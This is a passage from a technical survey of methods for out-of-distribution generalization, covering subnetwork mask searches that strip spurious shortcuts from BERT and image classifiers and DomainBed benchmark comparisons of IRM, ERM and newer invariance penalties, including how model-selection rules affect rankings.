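Mask training is also a form of learning. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune (train further) for a particular task. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 84 million weights in the layers they masked, so training a mask involves 84 million yes-or-no choices about which weights to keep. They found masks for a BERT that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and with less than half the weights removed, the masked models were competitive with a fully fine-tuned BERT. The masks must have supplied much of what fine-tuning normally supplies. A robust subnetwork may therefore be something the mask search built out of useful parts, rather than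 a finished solution already in the network.

### Finding the mask with shifted images and without them

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues tried both kinds of search on a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021). Each digit has its own colour. In one training environment, every image has its digit's colour, while in the other, 90% do and the rest have random colours. All test images have random colours. There is no label noise, so shape predicts the label perfectly. A network trained with ERM classified 98.1% of training images and 57.8% of test images correctly.

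The search with shifted data used one part of the randomly coloured images to train the mask and the other to test it. It found a subnetwork of the ERM network that recognized digits much better than the full network did, although no weight had changed.

Their next experiment builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis. In its original form, this says that a large network contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting weights, can match the full network. Zhang and colleagues proposed that some subnetwork can do better than the full network on shifted data. They tested this in four steps:

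1. Train the full network with ERM.
2. Find a mask using the randomly coloured images.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before any training.
4. Train those weights on the ordinary, biased training data.

The resulting "oracle subnetwork" beat the full network by a large margin on random colours and matched it on data like the training set. Random subnetworks of the same size stayed below 60%, even when they kept the same fraction of weights in each layer as the oracle did, so reducing the network's size was not enough to produce the gain. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the surviving weights fresh random values in the third step, which shows that the mask depends on the particular starting weights.

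The final step trains no weights on shifted images, but those images still influence the model because they were used to choose the mask. They formally resemble selection data, since they only help choose among candidates. But picking the best of twenty finished models extracts about four bits of information from the selection data, while a mask search can extract far more. Zhang and colleagues accept that comparing the oracle with ordinary training is unfair, because ordinary training had no shifted images. They present the comparison only as evidence that structure matters.

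Their practical method, modular risk minimization (MRM), repeats the four steps with a mask trained on the original training data. The loss for training the mask adds a penalty for keeping weights to the ordinary prediction error. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test sets. The last column shows ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation, which serves as a ceiling.

| Dataset | ERM | MRM | ERM on unbiased data |
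| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 57.8% | 73.0% | 99.0% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 43.7% | 54.9% | 72.4% |
| Objects on photographed scenes | 37.3% | 39.4% | 56.5% |

MRM came close to the oracle on digits, but its 2-point gain on photographed scenes was smaller than the spread between ERM's runs. The mask step can also be added to methods that use environment labels, and it raised group DRO from 78.3% to 85.5% on digits.

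MRM never compares environments, so by Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem its success must depend on an assumption. Zhang and colleagues illustrate that assumption with a simple model. One invariant feature always matches the label, and 1,000 spurious features each match it 55% of the time in training. A majority vote of the spurious features is then right about 99.9% of the time in training, but only half the time once those features become random. ERM may well learn the vote, because the many features together separate the classes by a wide margin. A classifier limited to two features can't rely on a vote, so it has to use the invariant feature to avoid errors. Penalizing size therefore helps if the invariant feature is the better predictor and takes up less of the network.

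Both conditions hold for the coloured digits, where shape predicts the label perfectly and colour matches it in about 95% of the pooled training images. They fail in the original Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the training labels better than shape does and a network needs very few weights to tell red from green, so a search for a small, accurate subnetwork would keep colour. Zhang and colleagues say they left out label noise so that the search could find the invariant feature.

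### BERT under three kinds of mask search

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, on three language tasks. Each has a training set with a known shortcut and a test set that removes it:

- **Inference.** In MultiNLI, sentence pairs that share many words usually have the label "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other. HANS breaks that link.
- **Paraphrase.** The model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Shared words again give the answer away in training. The PAWS test sets contain pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.
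- **Fact-checking.** The model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In the FEVER dataset, the wording of the claim alone often reveals the label. Fever-Symmetric is a test set designed to expose models that ignore the evidence.

BERT fine-tuned in the ordinary way had good accuracy on data like the training set and much lower accuracy on the shifted tests. The search for subnetworks started from this biased model.

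#### Ordinary mask training

The first search used only the original training data and the usual loss. Subnetworks with up to 70% of the weights removed kept at least 95% of the full model's performance on in-distribution data. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement on HANS and PAWS as "small but perceivable", and they don't claim one on Fever-Symmetric. They suggest that pruning may happen to remove some weights tied to the shortcut. They also discuss an earlier study by Du and colleagues, which found that pruning generally made BERT less robust. Pruning without any information about the shortcut is evidently not a reliable way to remove it.

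#### A loss built on knowledge of the shortcut

The next search also used only the original training data, but the researchers specified the shortcut. They trained a simple linear classifier, the bias model, on hand-made features. For inference and paraphrase, these features measured word overlap, such as the percentage of words in one sentence that also occurred in the other, and whether one sentence appeared inside the other as an unbroken string. For fact-checking, the bias model used only the claim.

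They then trained the mask with a loss called product of experts. If $p_m$ is the masked network's predicted distribution over the labels, $p_b$ is the bias model's and $y$ marks the correct label, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{poe}}=-\,y\cdot\log\operatorname{softmax}(\log p_m+\log p_b).$$

The softmax multiplies the two predictions label by label and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose two sentences share nearly all their words, the bias model gives entailment 90% and each of the other two labels 5%, and the masked network gives each label a third. Under the usual loss, the network's loss is 1.1 whichever label is correct. Under product of experts, the loss is 0.1 if the correct label is entailment and 3.0 if it is contradiction. Learning to detect word overlap would barely reduce the loss, because the bias model already does that. Most of the remaining loss comes from examples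 where word overlap points to the wrong label, so the search favours weights that handle them. This works only if MultiNLI contains some of these examples.

Subnetworks found with this loss did better on the shifted tests than those from the ordinary search, and kept over 95% of the full model's performance on familiar data. They performed well at sparsities from 20% to 70%. The table gives results for two stronger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base (a variant of BERT with improved pretraining), using only masks from the product-of-experts search.

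| Model | Weights removed | MultiNLI | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-base, usual loss | None | 87.1% | 68.3% |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | None | 86.6% | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa-base, usual loss, then masked | 50% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| BERT-large, usual loss | None | 86.8% | 69.4% |
| BERT-large, product of experts | None | 86.3% | 76.3% |
| BERT-large, usual loss, then masked | 50% | 85.5% | 75.4% |
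| BERT-large, usual loss, then masked | 70% | 77.5% | 60.2% |

The mask raised HANS accuracy by 6 to 7 points and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1 to 2 points. But fine-tuning the whole model with the same loss gave slightly better results on both datasets. The robustness therefore seems to come from the loss, and hence from the researchers' knowledge of the shortcut, while the mask makes the model smaller. Liu and colleagues' results for BERT-base are consistent with this, since subnetworks taken from a model already fine-tuned with product of experts were no more robust than that model.

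This search used no HANS examples, but its bias features describe the shortcut that HANS removes, so someone had to discover that shortcut first. Results on shifted tests also influenced the training procedure. Liu and colleagues noticed that performance on these tests kept improving during mask training, while performance on familiar data peaked early, dipped and recovered. Choosing the stopping point by familiar data would have favoured early masks that generalized badly, so they considered only the last 30% of training and picked the point with the best performance on familiar data. A developer could apply this rule without shifted data, but would have had no reason to adopt it without seeing results on such data.

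Liu and colleagues' results on the Quora version of PAWS also need careful interpretation. In this test set, 71.8% of the pairs are not paraphrases, but a biased model labels most of them as paraphrases. Switching from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" would raise accuracy from 28.2% to 71.8%. At sparsities of 70% to 90%, some subnetworks improved on PAWS while their performance on ordinary paraphrase data collapsed. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the label imbalance and discount it, even though they score PAWS with a weighted F1 measure meant to reduce this problem.

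#### Adding shifted training data

For the third search, Liu and colleagues added shifted examples to the training set and returned to the usual loss. For natural language inference, they added 30,000 HANS training examples to the 392,702 from MultiNLI. They call the result an upper bound on what BERT subnetworks can achieve.

The subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT-base with 20% to 70% of the weights removed reached nearly 100% accuracy on HANS and stayed close to the full model's accuracy on MultiNLI. The larger BERT-large reached only 75.4% on HANS with knowledge of the shortcut but no HANS examples. On PAWS and Fever-Symmetric, the shifted data also closed much, but not all, of the gap between familiar and shifted performance. Fever-Symmetric has no training set, so the researchers used ten copies of a 708-example development set instead. They suspect that the set's small size explains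 a weaker result on one of the two Fever-Symmetric tests.

The table sets the three searches side by side for inference.

| Search | Information about the shift | Result on HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual loss, original data | None | Small gain over the full model |
| Product of experts, original data | Hand-made features of the shortcut | About 75% (RoBERTa-base and BERT-large) |
| Usual loss, HANS examples added | 30,000 labelled examples | Nearly 100% (BERT-base) |

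The third search shows that deleting some weights and leaving the rest unchanged can make a network that normally gives biased answers give almost unbiased ones. It doesn't show that a mask trained on one kind of shift protects against another, because the added HANS examples come from the same dataset as the test examples and are therefore labelled target data.

Even that doesn't mean ordinary fine-tuning had already produced an unbiased solution. A search of the pretrained BERT, before any fine-tuning on inference, also found masks with very high accuracy on HANS, though lower accuracy on MultiNLI. This BERT had not been trained on the task, so it must have learned it from the labelled examples used in the search. The same may be partly true of the masks for the fine-tuned model.

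Fine-tuning did help, however. With the product-of-experts loss, a search that started from the pretrained weights took longer and ended with worse accuracy, especially on HANS, than one that started after fine-tuning. Starting about 55% of the way through fine-tuning worked almost as well as starting at the end.

In a variant that resembles Zhang and colleagues' oracle, they included HANS examples when finding the mask, then reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them with the usual loss. With half the weights removed, accuracy on HANS was nearly 90%. If the fine-tuning used only MultiNLI, as their description implies, then choosing which weights to keep was enough to preserve most of the benefit of the HANS examples, even though the model was then trained on biased data.

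### Minority examples as the clue

In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that a mask search such as MRM's will keep spurious weights unless it counts minority examples, the few that contradict the shortcut, much more heavily.

To see why, suppose a frozen linear classifier gives weight 1 to an invariant feature that always matches the label, and weight 0.1 to each of 100 spurious features. Each spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time in training and half the time in the test. With all the weights kept, the score for the correct label averages 10 in training, so the classifier almost never makes an error and the logistic loss is practically zero. In the test, the spurious features only add noise, and the classifier is wrong about 16% of the time.

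Deleting the 100 spurious weights would remove all the test errors. But the score would then always be 1, and because the remaining weight is frozen, the training loss would rise to 0.31. The search would therefore delete the spurious weights only if a penalty on size outweighed this increase in loss. If the training data were balanced, so that each spurious feature matched the label half the time, the loss would be about 0.41 with the spurious weights and 0.31 without them, so deleting them would reduce the training loss.

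Park and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion, but it is less convincing than the argument about the loss. It gives upper bounds on the training and test errors. The training bound falls as the mask keeps more spurious weights, but the test bound has no corresponding term. Adding enough contrary examples makes the two bounds equal. If a spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, contrary examples must make up about 47% of the new mixture. However, a gap between two upper bounds does not prove a gap between the errors. In the example above, the test bound is 1.34, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

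Their method, debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP), works without labels for the spurious feature:

1. Train a deliberately biased model, using a loss that emphasizes examples it already finds easy. Treat its mistakes as the minority examples.
2. Train the main network normally and freeze it.
3. Train a mask on all the data, with extra weight on the suspected minority examples. A contrastive term in the loss also pulls the network's internal representations of majority and minority examples of the same class closer together.
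4. Fine-tune the surviving weights with the same loss, without resetting them.

The table compares it with MRM and with LfF, which uses no mask. The second column gives the share of training images that contradict the shortcut. In the corrupted photographs, the type of damage correlates with the class. Accuracy is measured on balanced test data, except for faces, where it is measured only on test images that contradict the shortcut.

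| Dataset | Minority share | ERM | MRM | LfF | DCWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 83.7% | 93.4% |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.5% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 35.9% |
| Corrupted photographs | 5% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 46.2% | 56.2% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 60.4% |

MRM did no better than ERM on coloured digits at either level, though it gained 15 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With 5% contrary images, ERM reached 95.2% here, compared with only 57.8% in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, where roughly the same share of images broke the rule. The dataset versions and training procedures differ, but MRM's original gain may depend on an ERM baseline that better training would have improved without MRM.

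Most of DCWP's gain seems to come from reweighting the examples. Park and colleagues tested the method's components on coloured digits with 1% minority images, using an optimizer that lowered all the scores. ERM reached 43.1%. Giving the suspected minority examples extra weight, without a mask, raised this to 73.2%. Adding the contrastive term raised it to 79.3%, and adding the mask raised it to 88.0%. The mask mattered more on CelebA hair colour, where worst-group accuracy was 67.9% without it and 79.3% with it. JTT, which uses no mask, reached 76.8%.

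DCWP depends on finding the minority examples, but it tolerates many mistakes. On a set of corrupted photographs in which 1% were minority images, 86% of the examples it selected were from that minority, and its accuracy was 41.6%. When Park and colleagues selected examples with an ordinary model stopped early in training, instead of the specially biased one, only 20% were minority images. Accuracy fell to 36.2%, still slightly above the best competing method's 34.6%.

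The method needs no separate shifted dataset for training, but it does need a few examples that break the shortcut. Like EIIL, it assumes that the biased model's mistakes indicate which examples these are. In the face experiments, Park and colleagues used shifted data for model selection, because they chose the model with the best accuracy on balanced data.

#### The objection that mask searches use shifted data

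In *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) write that earlier studies search for subnetworks using MRM "with out-domain data". They consider this unfair in comparisons between methods, and say the resulting subnetworks generalize less well than they could. The unfairness objection applies to Zhang and colleagues' oracle, which did use test-like images, but not to MRM, whose mask search uses only the training data.

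Their alternative, spurious feature-targeted pruning (SFP), assumes that examples with an unusually low loss are the ones the network classifies by the shortcut. During training, it penalizes the network's internal response to those examples, which is meant to weaken the features used to classify them. As Wang and colleagues say, SFP requires no additional out-of-distribution dataset, but it still depends on shifted examples inside the training data. They define the training set as a large in-distribution part plus a small "out-of-distribution" part, which consists of images without the usual link between background and label. In the coloured-digit experiment, 20% of images in one training environment and 40% in the other had random colours. The algorithm also takes the relative sizes of the two parts as an input, so it needs an estimate of how common the shifted examples are.

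| Dataset | ERM | MRM | SFP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 62.2% | 81.0% | 84.3% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 59.2% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Objects on photographed scenes | 27.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |

These experiments partly support the performance objection to MRM. MRM helped a lot on digits, barely helped on coloured backgrounds, and slightly hurt on scenes, where it also lowered group DRO's accuracy from 31.3% to 29.4%. But SFP's advantage over ERM or MRM outside the digits is at most about 2 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied, and Zhang and colleagues' runs on similar datasets often varied by about 2 points. The two papers' scores are also not directly comparable, because the digit experiments used different levels of correlation.

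### Environment labels as the clue

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets*, use environment labels to decide which weights to remove. They first measured how much each weight's gradient differs between environments, as a sign of how sensitive the weight is to a shift. In subnetworks found by MRM and by a related method that combines masks with IRM, the remaining weights were almost as sensitive as the deleted ones, so those searches had evidently not separated stable weights from unstable ones.

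Their method, EVIL (exploring variant parameters for invariant learning), gives the two sets of weights different tasks. The kept weights learn to predict the label, and the removed weights learn to predict which environment an example came from. At regular intervals the method swaps some of them:

- It removes the kept weights with the smallest gradients on the label task, since they contribute least to predicting the label.
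- It restores the removed weights with the smallest gradients on the environment task, since they respond least to differences between environments.

The number of swaps shrinks as training goes on. EVIL needs varied training data with environment labels, but its search uses no target data. Huang and colleagues report that adding EVIL to ERM improved average accuracy by 2.4% on DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of benchmarks. This is a modest gain on environments left out of training.

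The method assumes that spurious features reveal the environment. In their theoretical example, Huang and colleagues set every spurious feature equal to the environment's index. This is a reasonable approximation for hospital slides, where the stain can identify the hospital, but a bad one for Colored MNIST. Red and green are equally common in both training environments, and only the relation between colour and label changes, so predicting the environment from colour alone would be no better than guessing. Shape and colour agree in 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other, so even the best possible prediction from both would be right only 52.5% of the time. The environment task would therefore give EVIL almost no basis for removing the colour weights, although IRM can detect the problem from the same data because it uses the labels within each environment.

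### Whether general and shortcut behaviour have separate parts

All these methods assume that deleting the shortcut can leave the general behaviour intact. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, question this for language models. They pruned fine-tuned models and found subnetworks that performed about equally well on familiar data but generalized very differently. All of these subnetworks shared a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. If the model held competing solutions, the subnetworks that generalize should have been largely distinct from those that don't. The shared heads appear early in training and compute shallow features that don't generalize by themselves. The model generalizes by adding more heads that use the shared heads' output.

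On this account, a search that deleted the shallow heads would also disable the heads built on top of them. Liu and colleagues' results at high sparsity are consistent with this. With 90% of BERT-base's weights removed at a fixed sparsity, accuracy was about 72% on MultiNLI but only about 53% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The heavily pruned model could still use shallow cues, but little else. Their successes at moderate sparsity don't contradict the account, because their masks delete individual weights and so can keep a shallow head while changing how later parts of the network use its output.

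Csordás and colleagues report that common networks fail to reuse submodules, which is a different obstacle. If a network performs the same operation with different weights in different contexts, a mask trained on one set of inputs may keep the weights for those inputs and delete weights that other inputs need. A search on a narrow dataset could then produce a subnetwork that looks stable only because it wasn't tested on a wider range of inputs.

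Researchers have recently begun using circuits, small sets of internal components said to carry out one behaviour, to predict generalization. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures whether a model uses the same circuit across different inputs for a task, and finds in three case studies that this consistency helps predict how the model generalizes. The measurement requires more than one kind of input because it compares circuits across them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from internal features that help cause the answer. On shifted inputs, these features predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. Both studies assess existing models without changing their answers.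 A developer could use such predictions to decide when not to trust a model, but would still need a way to make it rely on the stable mechanism.

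## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

Most of the gains described so far come from datasets that researchers built around a known shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether methods designed for shifted data also beat ERM on more ordinary image collections when all methods use the same networks, data and tuning. Most later comparisons start from their test suite, DomainBed, and its results are the main support for the performance objection.

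### How DomainBed works

DomainBed contains seven datasets. Two of them, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, use handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, each environment has digits rotated by a different angle. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of the picture. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations.

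For each dataset, the researchers hide each environment in turn, train on the others, measure accuracy on the hidden one, and average the results. The first release compared nine methods: ERM, IRM, group DRO, Mixup, MLDG, DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD. Mixup trains on blends of images from different environments. MLDG temporarily holds out some training environments to simulate testing on new ones. The last four methods train the network so that its features have similar distributions in every environment.

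Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested each method with 20 random combinations of settings per hidden environment. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices so that the ranking would not depend on one lucky draw. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where the paper compared them. ERM reached 85.7% on PACS, up from 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, up from 65.5%. When the paper tested all nine methods under the same conditions, none beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever rule was used to choose settings.

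"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" suggests that ERM may have done well because of a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Outside the digit datasets, the researchers cropped and flipped images, changed their colours, and turned 10% of them grey. The paper describes augmentation as a way of removing features. Randomly changing colours, for example, encourages the network to ignore colour, so this version of ERM already includes some invariance chosen by hand. The researchers used no augmentation on Colored MNIST, where turning the images grey would have removed the misleading colour cue.

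### How the selection rule changes the ranking

The table shows each method's average accuracy over the seven datasets under the three selection rules from the start of the report, with its rank among the nine methods in brackets. The last column is the oracle.

| Method | Training environments | One environment left out | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.0% (3rd) | 63.8% (4th) | 68.9% (6th) |
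| IRM | 66.0% (8th) | 62.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) |
| CORAL | 67.2% (1st) | 63.9% (3rd) | 69.1% (tied 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8% (tied 4th) | 64.7% (1st) | 69.4% (1st) |
| Group DRO | 65.5% (9th) | 61.8% (7th) | 68.4% (8th) |

IRM rises from eighth place to second when its settings are chosen using data from the test environment. This rise comes entirely from Colored MNIST, since IRM's rank does not improve on the average of the other six datasets.

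| Rule | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | Other six: ERM | Other six: IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| One environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

If Colored MNIST is excluded, IRM ranks last of the nine methods under oracle selection. When settings are chosen on the training environments, IRM trails ERM across the other six datasets mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. The two methods are almost level on the remaining five.

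Each Colored MNIST figure is an average over three cases, each with a different environment hidden. In one case, the hidden environment is the reversed one, where colour is wrong 90% of the time. A model that scored 10% there and 73% in the other two cases would average 52%, about what every method scored when settings were chosen by validation on the training environments. A model that used only shape could average 75%. IRM came close to that with 70.2% under oracle selection, so its penalty can produce a good model, but validation on the training environments doesn't select it.

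Leaving out one environment for validation gives worse results on Colored MNIST, where ERM's accuracy of 34.2% is worse than guessing. With one of the three environments held out for testing and another for validation, only one is left for training, so IRM can't compare environments during the search for settings. The validation scores are also misleading. A model trained where colour usually predicts the label correctly does very badly where it usually doesn't, so the rule may select settings under which the network learns hardly anything.

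Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that validating on the training environments generally worked better than holding one of them out. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that 20 hyperparameter settings and three repetitions are too few to tune a deep network reliably, so they trained linear classifiers on fixed features from DINO, a pretrained vision model. These classifiers have one important hyperparameter, regularization strength (the pressure to keep the model simple), which Li and colleagues could search densely.

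Leaving out an environment raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on Terra Incognita and from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS with the larger DINO model, and made almost no difference on VLCS. It led to stronger regularization on all three datasets. This makes sense, because validating on held-back images from familiar environments favors models that learn details of those environments. In DomainBed, leaving out an environment lowered ERM's accuracy by 3.2 points on average, but the two studies disagree less than it seems, because about 2.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST, which Li and colleagues did not test.

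Li and colleagues also suggest why specialized methods have uneven results. Many of these methods restrict the network, so they may help by making it simpler, whether or not they make it more invariant. On PACS, accuracies covered roughly the same range across training checkpoints of an ordinary ERM network as they did across methods. A gain from an invariance penalty is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless the ERM baseline was regularized just as carefully.

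### Standings in 2025 and 2026

IRM's position on these datasets has hardly changed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita of 68.5% for IRM, 68.9% for ERM and 69.0% for V-REx, which penalizes differences in average error between environments. On PACS alone, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ERM, and most of that gap comes from sketches.

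Other methods have scored higher. In the table from Yeom and colleagues, SWAD reaches 72.0% by averaging a network's weights over part of its training, without an invariance penalty. Their own method, RC-ALIGN, reaches 73.0%, with settings chosen on the training environments. Its alignment term pulls the features of each class in one environment towards the same class's average in the others, and the method also simulates new environments by holding out some of the training ones. On VLCS, adding only the alignment term to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, and the full method reached 81.0%. This is some evidence that comparing environments can help even when settings are chosen without shifted data from outside the training environments, although RC-ALIGN is quite different from IRM.

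The size of such gains depends on which ERM figure a paper uses. Yeom and colleagues' ERM scores on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, 66.5% and 46.1%, match published DomainBed figures that other papers reuse. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists the same figures next to a new run of ERM, which reached 67.1% and 49.0%. Re-running changed the results more for IB-ERM, a version of ERM that penalizes features carrying unnecessary information. Its published accuracy on Terra Incognita was 56.4%, about 10 points above ERM's published score. In the re-runs it reached 50.3%, 1.3 points above ERM's new score, and on Office-Home it scored below ERM.

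Several controlled studies with settings chosen on the training environments have found no reliable gain over ERM:

- *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method that gives each training environment its own scaling factor. In 384 runs, it did worse than ERM on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The planned statistical test nevertheless gave a p-value of 0.125 before adjustment. With only four datasets, a two-sided test that uses just the direction of each difference can't give a smaller value, even when all four point the same way.
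- *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on data from phone sensors. None significantly beat ERM in either of two settings, and several were significantly worse in one of them. The closest competitor was ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned form of ERM, with an insignificant gain of 0.8 points.
- *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets for a causal method, using a frozen pretrained network. When the researchers trained the whole network, with photographs from PACS as the test environment, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

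The last result doesn't rule out gains on harder test environments, since photographs are the easiest part of PACS. But it suggests that a method can make up for a frozen network without improving results once the network is trained too.

#### A newer penalty that claims to beat IRM

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) argue in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that IRM's practical penalty is too weak when the training environments are similar. A network can make the penalty small by fitting the training data well, even if it uses a spurious feature. The original penalty averages a gradient over the examples in an environment and then squares the average. Their version squares each example's gradient before averaging. This lets them combine the penalties of different environments with negative as well as positive weights, which imitates an environment more extreme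 than any in the training data. A second variant also penalizes differences in this penalty between environments.

The two models used earlier to explain IRM illustrate the effect. One uses only colour, with 85% confidence, and the other uses only shape, with 75% confidence. Added over the two training environments, the original penalty is about 0.015 for the colour model and zero for the shape model. The new per-example penalty is about 0.77 for colour and 0.45 for shape. The gap is therefore about 20 times larger, but the shape model, which is the invariant one, now has a nonzero penalty too, because squaring each example's gradient prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling.

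The table gives test accuracy for the variant that penalizes differences, which was the more stable of the two on images. Colored FashionMNIST applies the same colouring to pictures of clothes. Bayesian IRM is an existing variant designed to reduce overfitting.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRM | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
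| IRM, new penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| Bayesian IRM, new penalty | 69.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 56.6% |

The best average over all four datasets is 69.5%, about 21 points above ordinary training (ERM). The whole lead comes from the two coloured datasets, where Yoshida and Slavakis chose settings using the test environment. On PACS and VLCS, where they chose settings using the training environments, no method in the table beats ERM by more than 0.7 points, and the PACS results for the new penalty varied by more than 3 points between runs. They also multiplied the penalty by 1,000,000 on the coloured datasets and by 1 on the others, a choice that relies on knowing what kind of shift to expect.

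In a simulated regression with two similar training environments, one variant of the new penalty reduced the error in the weights on the true causes to 0.22, compared with 0.80 for IRM, using settings chosen on validation data from those same environments. This supports the claim that the penalty improves on IRM, but Yoshida and Slavakis did not include ERM in that table, and the model had only ten adjustable weights.

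In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), IRM and V-REx did poorly on real image datasets even though every method's settings were chosen using the test environment. The paper's own method, which looks for training steps that help all environments, beat ERM on all of these datasets. But the results don't establish that a developer could find equally good settings without data from the test environment.

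### The fair-comparison objection

In DomainBed, the difference between IRM and ERM depends on which environments are used to choose each method's settings. IRM scores 2.2 points higher (69.2% to 67.0%) when only its settings are chosen on the test environment, 0.3 points higher when both methods' settings are, and 1.0 point lower when both methods' settings are chosen on the training environments. IRM's objective is the same in all three comparisons, so most of the 2.2-point gain comes from selection data that ERM didn't get. The objection that the comparison is unfair is right in a case like this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers label any result that used the test environment to choose settings and say how they limited access to it.

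Some people take the objection further and conclude that methods for shifted data should not use shifted data for model selection at all. There are three replies.

Developers often have some data from the new environment where they plan to use a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that they need a few labelled examples from that environment to evaluate the model. Once they have used those examples, they are no longer strictly testing it on an unseen environment. The textbook therefore calls benchmarking domain generalization contradictory, since researchers look at the same test environments repeatedly as they develop their methods.

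The second reply is that choosing between models takes less data than training one. This is true when the candidates differ a lot in accuracy. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRM was right 66.9% of the time in the test environment and ERM 17.1%. On 20 labelled test images, IRM would get about 13 right and ERM about 3, so ERM would almost never score higher. But the differences on real benchmarks are often about one point. If two models disagree on 10% of images, it takes about 4,000 labelled images before a one-point difference is twice its standard error. A hospital with that many labelled slides could use them for training, not just for choosing between two models.

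The third reply is that a comparison is fair when every method receives the selection data. DomainBed's oracle results meet this condition, and on Colored MNIST IRM still beats ERM by almost 12 points. The selection data raised ERM's accuracy by 6.5 points and IRM's by 18.4. Unlike ERM, IRM has a penalty that directly discourages the use of colour, and the weight of that penalty must be chosen well. IRM's advantage comes from the penalty and the selection data together, since neither was enough alone.

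Giving every method equal access to shifted data makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that an invariance method can work without that data. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, training on the shifted examples, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they retrained a network's last layer. For a developer who has labelled shifted data, the relevant comparison is between using it to tune a penalty and using it to fit part of the model.

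Choosing a model by its performance in the test environment can also favor the wrong one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. A reference model with access to that environment scored extremely well because it relied entirely on the reversed correlation, and it would have failed elsewhere. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several hidden environments, because settings that suit one by accident are less likely to suit them all. In its experiments, choosing settings on test data gave less of an advantage when there were more test environments.

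### What these benchmarks cannot show

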